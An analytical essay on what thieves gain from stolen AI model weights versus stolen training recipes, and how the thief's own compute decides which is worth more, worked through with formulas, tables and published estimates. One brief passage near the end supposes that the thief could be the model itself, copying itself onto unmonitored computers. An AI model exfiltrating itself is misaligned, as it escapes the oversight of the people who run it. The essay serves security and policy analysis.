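# Stolen Training Recipes, Stolen Model Weights and the Thief's Own Compute

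## What a thief can take from an AI lab, and what compute is for

An AI lab, a company that develops large AI models, holds two kinds of valuable secret, model weights and training recipes. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a finished model, and the recipe is the know-how for producing such models. A rival could obtain either, and how much it gains depends largely on its compute, the computing power used to develop and run AI models. People measure compute in arithmetic operations or in chips multiplied by time.

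The value of a training recipe depends on how much compute its holder has. As a simplified example, suppose a broker offers either the weights or the recipe of the world's best model to two buyers: a state with a few thousand advanced AI chips, and a company with as many chips as the lab that built the model. The state has good reason to take the weights, because it may well have enough chips to run the model for its own officials but has nowhere near enough to train one like it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* makes this argument about states that export controls cut off from advanced chips, since a leading training run costs close to $1 billion and needs the hardware they lack. The company, however, can train its own models. The weights would also be useful to it, but they would give it only one model, while the recipe could improve every model it trains from then on.

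### Model weights

A large AI model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies. They start out random. Training feeds the network enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to improve the network's predictions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, divides training into pre-training, in which the model learns from much of the public internet to predict what comes next in a text, and post-training, which refines the model. When training stops, the weights stop changing, and the lab stores them in a file.

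RAND, an American research organisation, says a model's weights are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and compute, and calls them an AI organisation's crown jewels. Yet copying them costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about as much as an ordinary laptop's drive holds. The copy performs exactly as the original does, and the lab still has its own. Whoever has the copy doesn't need to know how the lab made the model, but does need software and chips to run it.

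### Training recipes

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives the most careful definition of the other secret, the training recipe. It defines "algorithmic insights" as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The term covers working implementations as well as ideas, but excludes compute, model weights, raw datasets and whatever the whole field of machine learning already knows. Because raw datasets are excluded, a thief with the recipe learns how the lab cleans and mixes its data but still has to find the data.

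Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort these insights by the stage at which they apply. Pretraining and training-time insights concern how a lab designs and trains the network. For example, the "Chinchilla" finding of 2022 showed how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. Many labs had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text. Post-training insights improve an existing model, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a separate model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the main model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted scores.

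The remaining category covers deployment and inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model write every word. Techniques like this are not strictly know-how for making a model, so RAND's term is a little broader than the everyday sense of "training recipe". The categories also overlap. The report treats distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, both as a training method and as a way to make deployment cheaper.

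A thief needs very different amounts of compute to use these categories. A better way to divide a pretraining budget is useless to someone who lacks the compute for pretraining. Post-training and inference methods take little compute to apply, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use them to get much more out of models that anyone can download. A state with stolen weights and few chips would also badly want something like speculative decoding, because it gets more output from the same chips. The broker offers weights to the buyer with few chips and recipes to the buyer with many. That pairing fits pretraining know-how best and the other categories less well.

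A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its training recipe is spread across source code, internal documents, messages between colleagues and the memories of the people who developed it. Some parts are tiny. Participants in a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other parts are huge, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. The recipe also includes knowledge of which ideas the lab tried without success. A theft of weights therefore tends to be all or nothing, whereas a theft of recipes can yield any fraction of the whole, and the thief may not know which fraction.

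### Where the two secrets overlap

Stolen weights give away part of the recipe. The file's layout reflects the network's architecture, meaning the number and width of its layers and how they connect. Banerjee, a blogger on AI security, writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say more loosely that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, which is why they build their protections for know-how on top of protections for weights. Neither source tests the point. Banerjee's narrower view is plausible for most of what makes a recipe expensive to discover, since the weights contain no record of the data mixture, the training schedule or the failed attempts.

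Banerjee allows one exception, which is that a thief could ask a stolen model about the lab's internal documents if the lab had trained the model on them. Banerjee adds in the same post that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too, in which case the thief never faces the broker's choice.

A thief with the full recipe but no compute has no model to run. A thief with the recipe, compute and different data would get a model of similar quality but with different weights.

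### Three uses of compute

Labs use compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments are trial runs, most of them small, that a lab uses to find out what works. The final training run produces the model the lab releases. Inference then serves that model to users, for as long as anyone uses it.

The final training run accounts for a small part of an AI lab's compute spending, though it gets most of the public attention. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips, models and spending, used press reports of OpenAI's investor documents to estimate that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. The $5 billion is partly guesswork, because OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of research compute over several years and Epoch AI had to assume how many. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account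 for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at 9.6% of the R&D figure, or a little under half a billion dollars. On these estimates, about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year went to final runs, 26% to inference and the remaining two-thirds to the rest of R&D. The inference figure probably omits Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models in its own products.

To check whether OpenAI was a special case, Denain and Wu looked at two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, and final training runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of that spending, respectively. The uncertainty is large. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video model, whose cost is especially hard to estimate.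 The rest of the R&D spending covers generating synthetic training data and training models that are never released, as well as experiments. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final run's share of computation is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending.

The mix of uses varies between labs and over time. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Inference took a much larger share of that spending than it did at OpenAI in 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total.

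A rival can have enough compute for one of these three uses and too little for another, even though chips can move between them, because the uses make different demands. Inference grows with the number of users, so a ministry that wants a model for a few hundred analysts needs a small fraction of the compute that a public chatbot needs. A final training run needs a large amount of compute however few users the model will have. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An owner of 5,000 H100s who ran them just as efficiently would need about two years to match the low ends of those ranges, and nine to match the high ends.

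Where the chips are also matters. Labs have usually done a big final run on one cluster, a large group of chips with fast connections between them, while experiments fit on many smaller clusters in different places. A company with scattered clusters could run experiments and serve its customers but have no cluster big enough for a large final run. A lab with a popular product can have a big enough cluster, but its researchers have to wait because customers are using the chips. The type of chip matters as well. Denain and Wu assume that training gets less out of Nvidia's H800 than out of the H100, because the H800 matches it in peak speed but has worse memory and slower links to other chips.

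### Effective compute

Two labs can put the same compute into a training run and come away with models of different quality, because one has the better recipe. Effective compute combines the two factors:

effective compute = compute of the training run × efficiency of the recipe

A recipe's efficiency here is relative to a reference recipe. If a new recipe reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, its efficiency is 3. A lab that runs 20,000 chips for 100 days uses 2 million chip-days. With the new recipe, its effective compute is 6 million chip-days, so a rival using the reference recipe would need 60,000 of the same chips for 100 days to get as far.

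Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023, so better recipes alone raised effective compute nearly threefold a year. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these raise effective compute roughly fifteenfold a year.

A recipe's efficiency is a ratio measured at one level of performance, so a method that saves two-thirds of the compute in a small run may save less, or more, in a large one. Effective compute describes a single training run, so it leaves out the experiments that produced the recipe, even though they cost OpenAI far more than the final runs did.

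### Compute-poor and compute-rich

A thief is compute-poor if it has much less compute than the lab it steals from, and compute-rich if it has about as much or more. MiniMax, with $141 million to spend, is clearly compute-poor relative to OpenAI, whose R&D compute in 2024 cost about 35 times as much. But it had about two-thirds as much to spend as Z.ai, so calling it compute-poor relative to Z.ai would be an exaggeration. A thief can also be compute-rich for one use and compute-poor for another, with plenty of chips for the inference it wants to do but far too few for a final training run on the victim's scale.

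The relation also changes over time. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, a twofold gap would close in under two and a half years.

National compute totals are a poor guide, even when they differ as much as those of China and the United States, because what matters is how many chips the thief can put behind one project. Having a lot of compute also doesn't mean being good at AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest is used for other work or belongs to others. A cloud company or government that gathered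 enough of those chips in one place could be compute-rich relative to a leading lab while its own models lagged well behind. If it also had the engineers and data to use a stolen recipe, the recipe would be very valuable to it.

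## Why a recipe multiplies the thief's compute while weights replace it

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen weights and stolen training techniques give a thief different kinds of advantage. Someone who steals the weights of a leading model can run and adapt it immediately, without doing their own research. The researchers call the benefit of a stolen technique a "generative advantage", and they consider some techniques more valuable, in some respects, than any single model because the thief can reuse them. This holds only if the thief has enough compute, data and engineering talent to use the technique.

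One example of such a recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer. A thief that had learned this method before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained much more useful, generation after generation, though it would still have had to train those models itself. A thief can also use a stolen technique to close one particular gap instead of copying a whole system, or sell it to someone with the means to use it.

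In the same chapter, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen techniques could let a rival make up for weak hardware, which seems to conflict with the point that a recipe is useless without compute. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training on roughly a tenth of the compute. The two claims are compatible because a recipe makes up for some missing chips but never for all of them. DeepSeek also had substantial hardware, on which it spent well over $500 million by one estimate that they quote.

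They do not estimate what any theft is worth, and past thefts offer little evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, so any estimate has to come from arithmetic.

### Three models the thief could end up with

Effective compute, the compute of a training run times the efficiency of its recipe, is enough to compare the two thefts. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, counting better algorithms as well as more and faster chips. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the idea more exact. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number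 of weights and the amount of text it trains on. They then assumed that a better recipe makes a model perform as if it had more weights and more text, so in their formula progress in recipes multiplies the compute.

Let A be the efficiency of a recipe and C the compute available for a training run, with v for the victim and t for the thief. The thief can end up with one of three models:

the thief's own best model: A_t × C_t

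a model the thief trains with the stolen recipe: A_v × C_t

the stolen model: A_v × C_v

A stolen recipe changes the thief's algorithmic efficiency (A) but not its compute (C), so it multiplies whatever compute the thief already has. Stolen weights are the result of the victim's compute and recipe, so neither the thief's A nor its C enters the calculation.

Dividing the last line by the middle one gives C_v / C_t, the compute gap, because the recipe's efficiency cancels. A thief with a tenth of the victim's compute gets ten times as much effective compute from the weights as from the recipe, whether the stolen recipe is twice or fifty times as efficient as the thief's own.

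Suppose the victim spent 100 units of compute on its model, and its recipe is four times as efficient as the thief's. Then C_v = 100, A_v = 4 and A_t = 1. The victim's model has an effective compute of 400.

| Thief's compute | Own recipe | Stolen recipe | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 400 |
| 25 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 300 | 300 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 400 | 400 | 1,600 | 400 |
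| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 400 |

For a thief with 5 units of compute, the recipe is worth as much as having 20 units, and the weights are worth as much as having 400. At 100 units, the same as the victim spent, the recipe and the weights are worth the same. At 300 units, the recipe gives three times as much as the weights. From 400 units upwards, the weights add nothing, because the thief can already train a model as good as the stolen one with its own inferior recipe.

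The recipe quadruples the effective compute of every thief in the table, from the smallest to the largest. The weights help less as the thief's own compute grows. They multiply the effective compute of the thief's best model by 80 if it has 5 units, by 16 if it has 25, by 4 if it has 100 and by about 1.3 if it has 300. A thief with a lot of compute prefers recipes because weights add little to what it has, so the common summary that recipes are worth more to a thief with more compute is not quite right.

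A thief with between 100 and 400 units of compute would also gain from the weights, even though it has more compute than the victim, because it uses that compute much less efficiently. The width of this range depends on the gap between their recipes. If the recipes were equally good, the weights would stop being useful at exactly 100 units.

A thief who steals both the recipe and the weights, as Banerjee thinks likely, uses whichever gives more. Below 100 units of compute that is the weights, and the recipe goes unused until the thief has more chips.

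### When a good model is free

In the table, the thief's only alternative to stealing is training its own model, but it can usually download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) instead. Banerjee argues that if open models are only a couple of months behind the best closed ones, a stolen closed model isn't worth that much to a buyer.

If anyone can download a model with an effective compute of 200, stolen weights only double what a thief with 5 units can get, instead of multiplying it by 80. The recipe becomes useless to the same thief, because it would produce a model with an effective compute of just 20. It starts to help above 50 units, where it produces a model better than the free one. A thief with 100 units gets a doubling from either the recipe or the weights. Above 200 units, the thief's own model is better than the free one, so the original table applies.

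This holds only for know-how about pretraining. A thief with few chips could still apply stolen post-training methods, such as learning from human feedback, to the free model worth 200. Learning from human feedback is therefore a rather favourable example of what a recipe could do for such a thief.

### How large the gaps are

A fourfold recipe gap is a convenient number for an example, and it is hard to say what the right one is. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the most direct attempt. They collected 809 language models released between late 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, its release date and its developer. The developer's part is what remains after accounting for compute and date, and they convert it into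 a multiplier on compute:

multiplier = 10^(developer's effect ÷ effect of tenfold compute)

Tenfold compute raises the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong) by 0.789. DeepSeek's effect is 0.282, so its multiplier is 10^(0.282/0.789), or 2.3, meaning it got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer did. Microsoft's multiplier is 60.5. OpenAI's effect of 0.805 gives a multiplier of about 10.5, which would put the recipe gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek at about 4.6.

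That last figure is close to the example's, but it deserves little weight. The uncertainty on OpenAI's effect is nearly as large as the effect itself, and the training compute of big closed models comes from outside estimates. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which spend extra compute working through a problem before answering and have dominated the field since. Their multiplier also includes things a thief could not copy, such as the quality of a developer's datasets and the skill of its engineers. Even within a single developer, after the adjustments, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

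Gaps much larger than four are possible. Magic, an AI developer that says it does not yet have 100,000 chips, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its recipe matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an open model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. The run would cost about half a million dollars. This reverses the usual worry, because the lab with the better recipe is the one short of chips. If a company with a hundred times Magic's compute stole from it, the recipe would give the company a hundred times as much effective compute as the weights would.

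Compute gaps are usually even larger. Among the models that Mertens and colleagues collected, one at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much training compute as one at the 5th. The compute gap alone determines how far weights beat a recipe, so a model developer picked at random would gain much more by stealing a leading lab's weights than its recipe.

The recipe gap between two labs depends on how performance is measured, because effective compute does, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out. For example, Mertens and colleagues report that the whole field's progress over the period they studied was worth 7.5 times the compute on MMLU-Pro and 11 times on a set of hard mathematics problems. A thief interested in mathematics would therefore face a different gap from one interested in general knowledge, even with the same two recipes.

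### Complements in the strict sense

"A recipe is only valuable to someone with compute" means that a recipe is worth nothing to a thief with no compute. This is true here because the recipe multiplies the thief's compute, and anything times zero is zero. But it doesn't imply that recipes and compute are complements, because it would still be true if a thief with 300 units of compute gained no more from the recipe than one with 5.

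In *Complementarities and Systems*, Milgrom and Roberts (1994) call activities complements if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of another. When quantities vary smoothly, this means that differentiating the total value by one input and then by the other gives a positive result.

Let u = A × C be effective compute and let g(u) be what a model of that quality is worth to the thief. Differentiating g(A × C) by C gives A × g'(u), the value of a little more compute. Differentiating that by A gives

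g'(u) + u × g''(u)

g' is the value of one more unit of effective compute, and g'' is the rate at which that value changes. The g' term is positive because a better recipe gets more out of each chip. With diminishing returns, the g'' term is negative because the recipe has already given the thief more effective compute, so the next unit adds less. If the sum of the two terms is positive, recipe and compute are complements. If it is negative, they are substitutes, and if it is zero, the gain from the recipe doesn't depend on compute.

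On a graph of value against effective compute, with effective compute on a logarithmic scale, recipe and compute are complements where the line bends upwards, independent where it is straight and substitutes where it flattens out.

If value is proportional to effective compute, the sum is positive. The recipe is worth an extra 15 units to the thief with 5 units of compute and 900 to the thief with 300. A company whose income rose in proportion to its effective compute would be an example, though it's hard to think of one.

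The logarithm is the more usual assumption. With g(u) = log u, g' is 1/u and u × g'' is −1/u, so the sum is zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this form, relating a single scale of model capability to the logarithm of training compute. On its central estimates, a fourfold better recipe adds about 0.23 points on that scale, whether the thief has 5 units of compute or 5,000. Better recipes add around 0.3 points a year at a fixed amount of compute, so the thief gains about nine months of progress.

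The result is different again if we measure the recipe's benefit by prediction error. In the scaling law of Ho and colleagues, each increase in effective compute removes a share of the remaining error. Suppose the recipe quadruples effective compute, and this removes a quarter of the error. A thief whose error is 1.0 then gains 0.25 from the recipe, while a thief already at 0.4 gains only 0.1. By this measure, recipe and compute are substitutes at every level of compute.

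As the thief's compute grows, a better recipe adds more points to a model's test score until the score reaches about 50%, and fewer after that. If tenfold compute raises scores as much as Mertens and colleagues estimate, a recipe that makes compute four times as effective would lift a model from 10% to about 15% on MMLU-Pro, from 50% to 62%, or from 90% to 94%.

Whether recipes and compute are complements therefore depends on what the thief wants the model for. Near a performance ceiling they are substitutes. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s and can now gain little from more compute or a better recipe. Even there, a rich thief could use a better recipe to save money. If it trains the same model with a quarter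 of the compute, it can use the rest for experiments or for serving users.

Milgrom and Roberts stress that complementarity works in both directions, so if more chips make a recipe more valuable, having the recipe also makes additional chips more valuable. A state that steals a good recipe would then have a stronger reason to buy chips, whereas under the logarithmic assumption its reason would be no stronger than before.

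Their essay also bears on the data and talent in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' condition. Foreign firms that copied one Japanese practice at a time often gained little, because each practice depended on the others. Milgrom and Roberts argue that adopting only some parts of a good system can even make things worse. A training recipe may well be similar. A learning schedule that a lab tuned for its own data mixture could do badly on someone else's. If so, a thief with half of the recipe gets much less than half of the gain, and the thief's A in the formula is lower than the victim's.

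### When only a threshold matters

A thief may want a model that can do one particular thing, such as find flaws in software, and care little about models that are better or worse than that. Pilz and colleagues describe thresholds of this sort. Language models trained on very little compute can hardly write a coherent sentence, but with enough compute they become good enough to run a chatbot.

Suppose the capability needs an effective compute of 50, with the other numbers as before. A thief with 50 units or more can train such a model with its own recipe and doesn't need to steal anything. A thief with 20 units can't, but the stolen recipe raises its effective compute to 80, which is enough. A thief with 5 units reaches only 20 with the recipe and still fails. The stolen recipe therefore gives the capability only to thieves with between 12.5 and 50 units, while stolen weights give it to every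 thief below 50.

| Effective compute needed | Recipe is decisive for thieves with | Weights are decisive for thieves with |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 to 50 units | less than 50 units |
| 300 | 75 to 300 units | less than 300 units |
| 600 | 150 to 600 units | no amount |

The band always runs from the requirement divided by the victim's efficiency to the requirement divided by the thief's own, so its top is four times its bottom. With a fiftyfold recipe gap, it would run from 1 unit to 50. The last row is different because the task needs an effective compute of 600 and the stolen model has only 400, and only a recipe can take a thief past the victim's model.

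In the threshold case, recipe and compute are first complements and then substitutes as the thief's compute grows. The recipe is worthless to a thief with 5 units of compute, decisive at 20 units, and worthless again at 60. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) reaches a similar result about governments' attempts to keep dangerous AI from spreading. In its model, actors compare a capability's value with the cost of getting it, and measures that raise the cost change the decisions of those close to the margin.

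Pilz and colleagues note that most thresholds are gradual, so the edges of these bands are blurry in practice. Still, the case helps make sense of a remark by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that a thief short of resources might use a recipe to close one specific gap. The formula alone doesn't explain this, but the case shows that the thief can do so if it was already fairly close.

### Which year's compute to compare

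C_v is the compute the victim already spent on the model, and C_t is the compute the thief can spend now or soon. Comparing the two labs' current compute therefore gives the wrong gap, and the error grows with the age of the stolen model.

Suppose a thief has a fifth of the victim's compute, and both grow their compute fivefold a year, the recent pace for leading training runs. When the victim trains its model on 100 units, the thief has 20, so the weights are worth five times as much effective compute as the recipe. A year later the victim has 500 units and the thief has 100. The thief still has only a fifth of the victim's compute, but it now has as much as the victim used to train the year-old model, so that model's weights are worth no more than its recipe. Even for a six-month-old model, the current gap between the labs overstates the advantage of the weights by a factor of more than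 two.

Weights also lose value as training improves. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats the value of stolen weights as the value of not having to train such a model, and estimates that it falls about fourfold a year as algorithms and chips improve. A thief therefore gains most from the newest weights, ideally those of a model the lab has not released yet.

A stolen recipe also loses its value over time, and nobody knows how fast. Estimates of how much the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 6-fold for models in general and 9-fold for frontier models, with a range of 3 to 40 for the latter. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change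 certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If the thief's own recipe improves as fast as the field's, it would make up a fourfold gap with the stolen recipe in 15 months at the slowest of these rates, about nine months at sixfold a year and four months at the fastest.

Stolen weights also give the thief a model sooner. It can run them as soon as it has set up the software and chips, whereas a recipe requires a training run first. A thief with a quarter of the victim's chips could use the same 100 units of compute by training for 400 days instead of 100. But if the compute needed for a model of that quality falls sixfold a year, it would fall about sevenfold in that time. A thief that expects to keep up with the field's progress does better to start later with a newer recipe than to spend more than a year on an old one.

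### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Two assumptions carry most of the result, and both favour thieves with little compute.

The first is that using the weights takes no compute. The table gives a thief with 5 units the full 400, but the thief still needs compute to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* predicts that if leading models come to need a lot of computation for each answer, running one on a wide scale will take far more compute than the stolen training did.

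The second assumption is that a recipe works equally well at any scale, so that a method four times as efficient in the victim's run of 100 units is also four times as efficient in the thief's run of 5. Ho and colleagues built this into their preferred formula, but they also tested versions in which better recipes change how steeply error falls as a model grows. Those versions predicted the performance of models held back from the fitting almost as well, so we can't really distinguish the two using the data from 2012 to 2023. If the alternative is right, a recipe that multiplies the victim's compute by four might multiply a small cluster's by two and a huge cluster's by six. The recipe's proportional gain would then grow with the thief's compute, and recipe and compute would be complements even on the logarithmic scale.

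## How much compute a thief needs to use stolen weights

The comparison between weights and recipes assumed that using stolen weights takes no compute. Lennart Heim, an information scientist at RAND, makes nearly the same assumption in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview about export controls. Heim says a country that lacks chips usually finds fewer new algorithms and slows down, but stealing weights is a "shortcut". Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file, and whoever gets the file needs far fewer chips, or none.

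A thief with a finished model's weights avoids paying for the final training run and for the experiments, failed jobs and synthetic data that led to the model. Epoch AI found the final run to be a small share of R&D compute spending. In OpenAI's case, the thief could avoid several billion dollars of compute spending, although OpenAI spent some of the money on models it had yet to release.

A thief still needs compute to run a stolen model, for a reason Heim gives in the same interview. A model that reasons before it answers might take ten seconds over a question that an older model answered in one, and the chips can't serve anyone else during that time. A country short of chips might therefore support 1 million users instead of 10 million. It would then collect less data and revenue, and could buy fewer chips for the next round.

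### When inference costs more than training

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, asks what would happen if training compute stayed at about GPT-4's level while the compute that models use on each task grew a hundredfold. He wrote after reports that leading labs had gained little from pre-training models much larger than GPT-4. Meanwhile, OpenAI's o1 did better on a hard mathematics test the more compute it used on each problem.

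Extra inference can substitute for extra training. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as five times as much pre-training, so a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to about 25 times as much pre-training. The weights hold only the original training, so a thief who copies them must run the extra inference on their own chips, for every task, to get the same performance.

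If training a model takes 100 units of compute and serving its users for a year takes 50, a thief that steals the model and serves as many users for a year saves 100 units out of 150, or two-thirds. If inference grows a hundredfold, the thief saves 100 units out of 5,100, or 2%. Ord expects open-weight models to matter less for the same reason, since their users would have to pay for all that inference themselves.

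The conclusion reverses if labs use the extra inference during training. A lab can run a model for a long time on each problem, keep the best results and train the next model to produce them quickly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. A neural network suggested moves, a search program ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead, and the network then learned to predict the search's choices. The improvement from the extra inference is then built into the weights, so a thief gets it without needing the compute that produced it.

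### The balance in 2026

Ord's condition does not hold in 2026, because training compute is still growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 25 times the usual estimate for GPT-4.

Inference has grown even faster, as Ord expected. It took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and, according to Epoch AI, roughly half of its compute in 2025. Over the same year, OpenAI's total capacity rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million. These figures suggest that its inference compute grew eight or nine times and its R&D compute about three times. The estimate is rough because it mixes shares of spending with year-end chip counts.

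New weights are still becoming more valuable, because each generation gets more training than the last. But a thief that wants to run a large service still has to pay for inference, and that part of Ord's argument doesn't depend on training levelling off.

Inference is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A thief gets only part of that benefit, because some of it comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones, and the stolen model stays the same size. Better chips and software do make the stolen model cheaper to run. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

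### How many copies a tenth of the chips can run

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) has the figures for a worked example. It estimates how fast the latest Nvidia hardware could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. The hardware comes in racks of 72 linked chips, and Nvidia had sold about 48,000 such racks by the end of 2025. A user needs about 35 tokens (words or pieces of words) of output a second for the speed to feel acceptable.

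How many tokens the racks can write depends heavily on how much text the model has to hold in context. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, which is typical of a chatbot, all the racks together could write 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is more typical of a coding agent, they could write 6 billion, and with 128,000 they could write 500 million. Dividing these totals by the number of racks, and then by the 35 tokens a second that each copy of the model writes, gives the number of copies one rack can run at the same time. Suppose the victim has 1,000 racks, or 72,000 chips, and the thief has 100 racks.

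| Input per request | Copies on one rack | Thief, 100 racks | Victim, 1,000 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 12,000 | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 3,600 | 360,000 | 3.6 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 300 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

A thief with a tenth of the chips can run a tenth as many copies of the model, which is still a lot. Heim describes a country with ten times the compute as having ten times as many AI "employees".

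The best closed models cost more to run than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's prices are about twice its costs while Moonshot charges little more than cost, so GPT-5.5 would need nearly four times as much compute per token. A thief with 100 racks could then run about 90,000 copies with medium inputs, or 7,500 with the longest inputs. If inference also grew by Ord's factor of 100, the thief could run only about 900 copies with medium inputs.

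A less skilled thief would also need more compute. Epoch AI's formulas, which leave out delays between chips and inefficient software, predict about 640,000 tokens a second for one rack with short inputs. After Epoch AI fitted the formulas to real measurements, the figure fell to 400,000. These estimates already include speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large model to check, raising output by 1.6 to 2 times. A thief without a good small model would have to train one or do without that gain.

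Small operators also get fewer tokens from each rack. Each time it writes a token for a user, the rack has to read the model's 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes almost a millisecond. One read serves everyone who is waiting, so the read time per person falls as more people use the rack. By Epoch AI's formulas, before the corrections, a rack that handles 100 requests at once writes only about a sixth as many tokens as one that handles 870. Beyond 870, arithmetic speed becomes the limit and extra requests no longer increase output.

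### What the thief wants the model for

A thief with a few valuable tasks needs very little compute. One rack can run 300 copies of a Kimi-sized model with the longest inputs, or about 80 copies of a model as compute-intensive as GPT-5.5. That would be enough for an intelligence service to search a few important programs for flaws. It is a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5, so Heim's shortcut works almost perfectly for this kind of thief.

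Banerjee lists several reasons to steal weights, and they require very different amounts of compute. One is misuse, where an attacker retrains the stolen model to remove its safeguards, then uses it for weapons development, bioterrorism or mass surveillance. Surveillance would take less inference than one might expect. On Epoch AI's figures, a single rack could process 8,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 36 million people and generate a short report on each person. A state could do that with a model it had downloaded for free, so surveillance is a weak reason to steal one.

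Some of the other thieves Banerjee considers need no compute at all. A state could sell the weights to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million, and activists who believe in open models could publish them. The value of the weights then depends on the chips of whoever buys or downloads them. Banerjee doubts that buyers would pay much, partly because they would face the same limits on using the model. The thief could also be the model itself, which might copy itself to computers that nobody monitors but would still need enough chips there to run.

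Running a public service takes the most compute, and Banerjee thinks a thief would not make money from it because a state like Russia has too few chips and customers to match OpenAI's prices. The thief might do better with a model that the victim had not yet released, but the victim could then release its own best model and win the customers back. The victim could also detect the theft, for example if it had trained the model to react to a secret phrase.

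The size of a leading service supports Banerjee's view. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and had revenue of $11.6 billion. A thief with a tenth of that compute and no research of its own might serve somewhat more than a tenth of Anthropic's customers, but nowhere near all of them.

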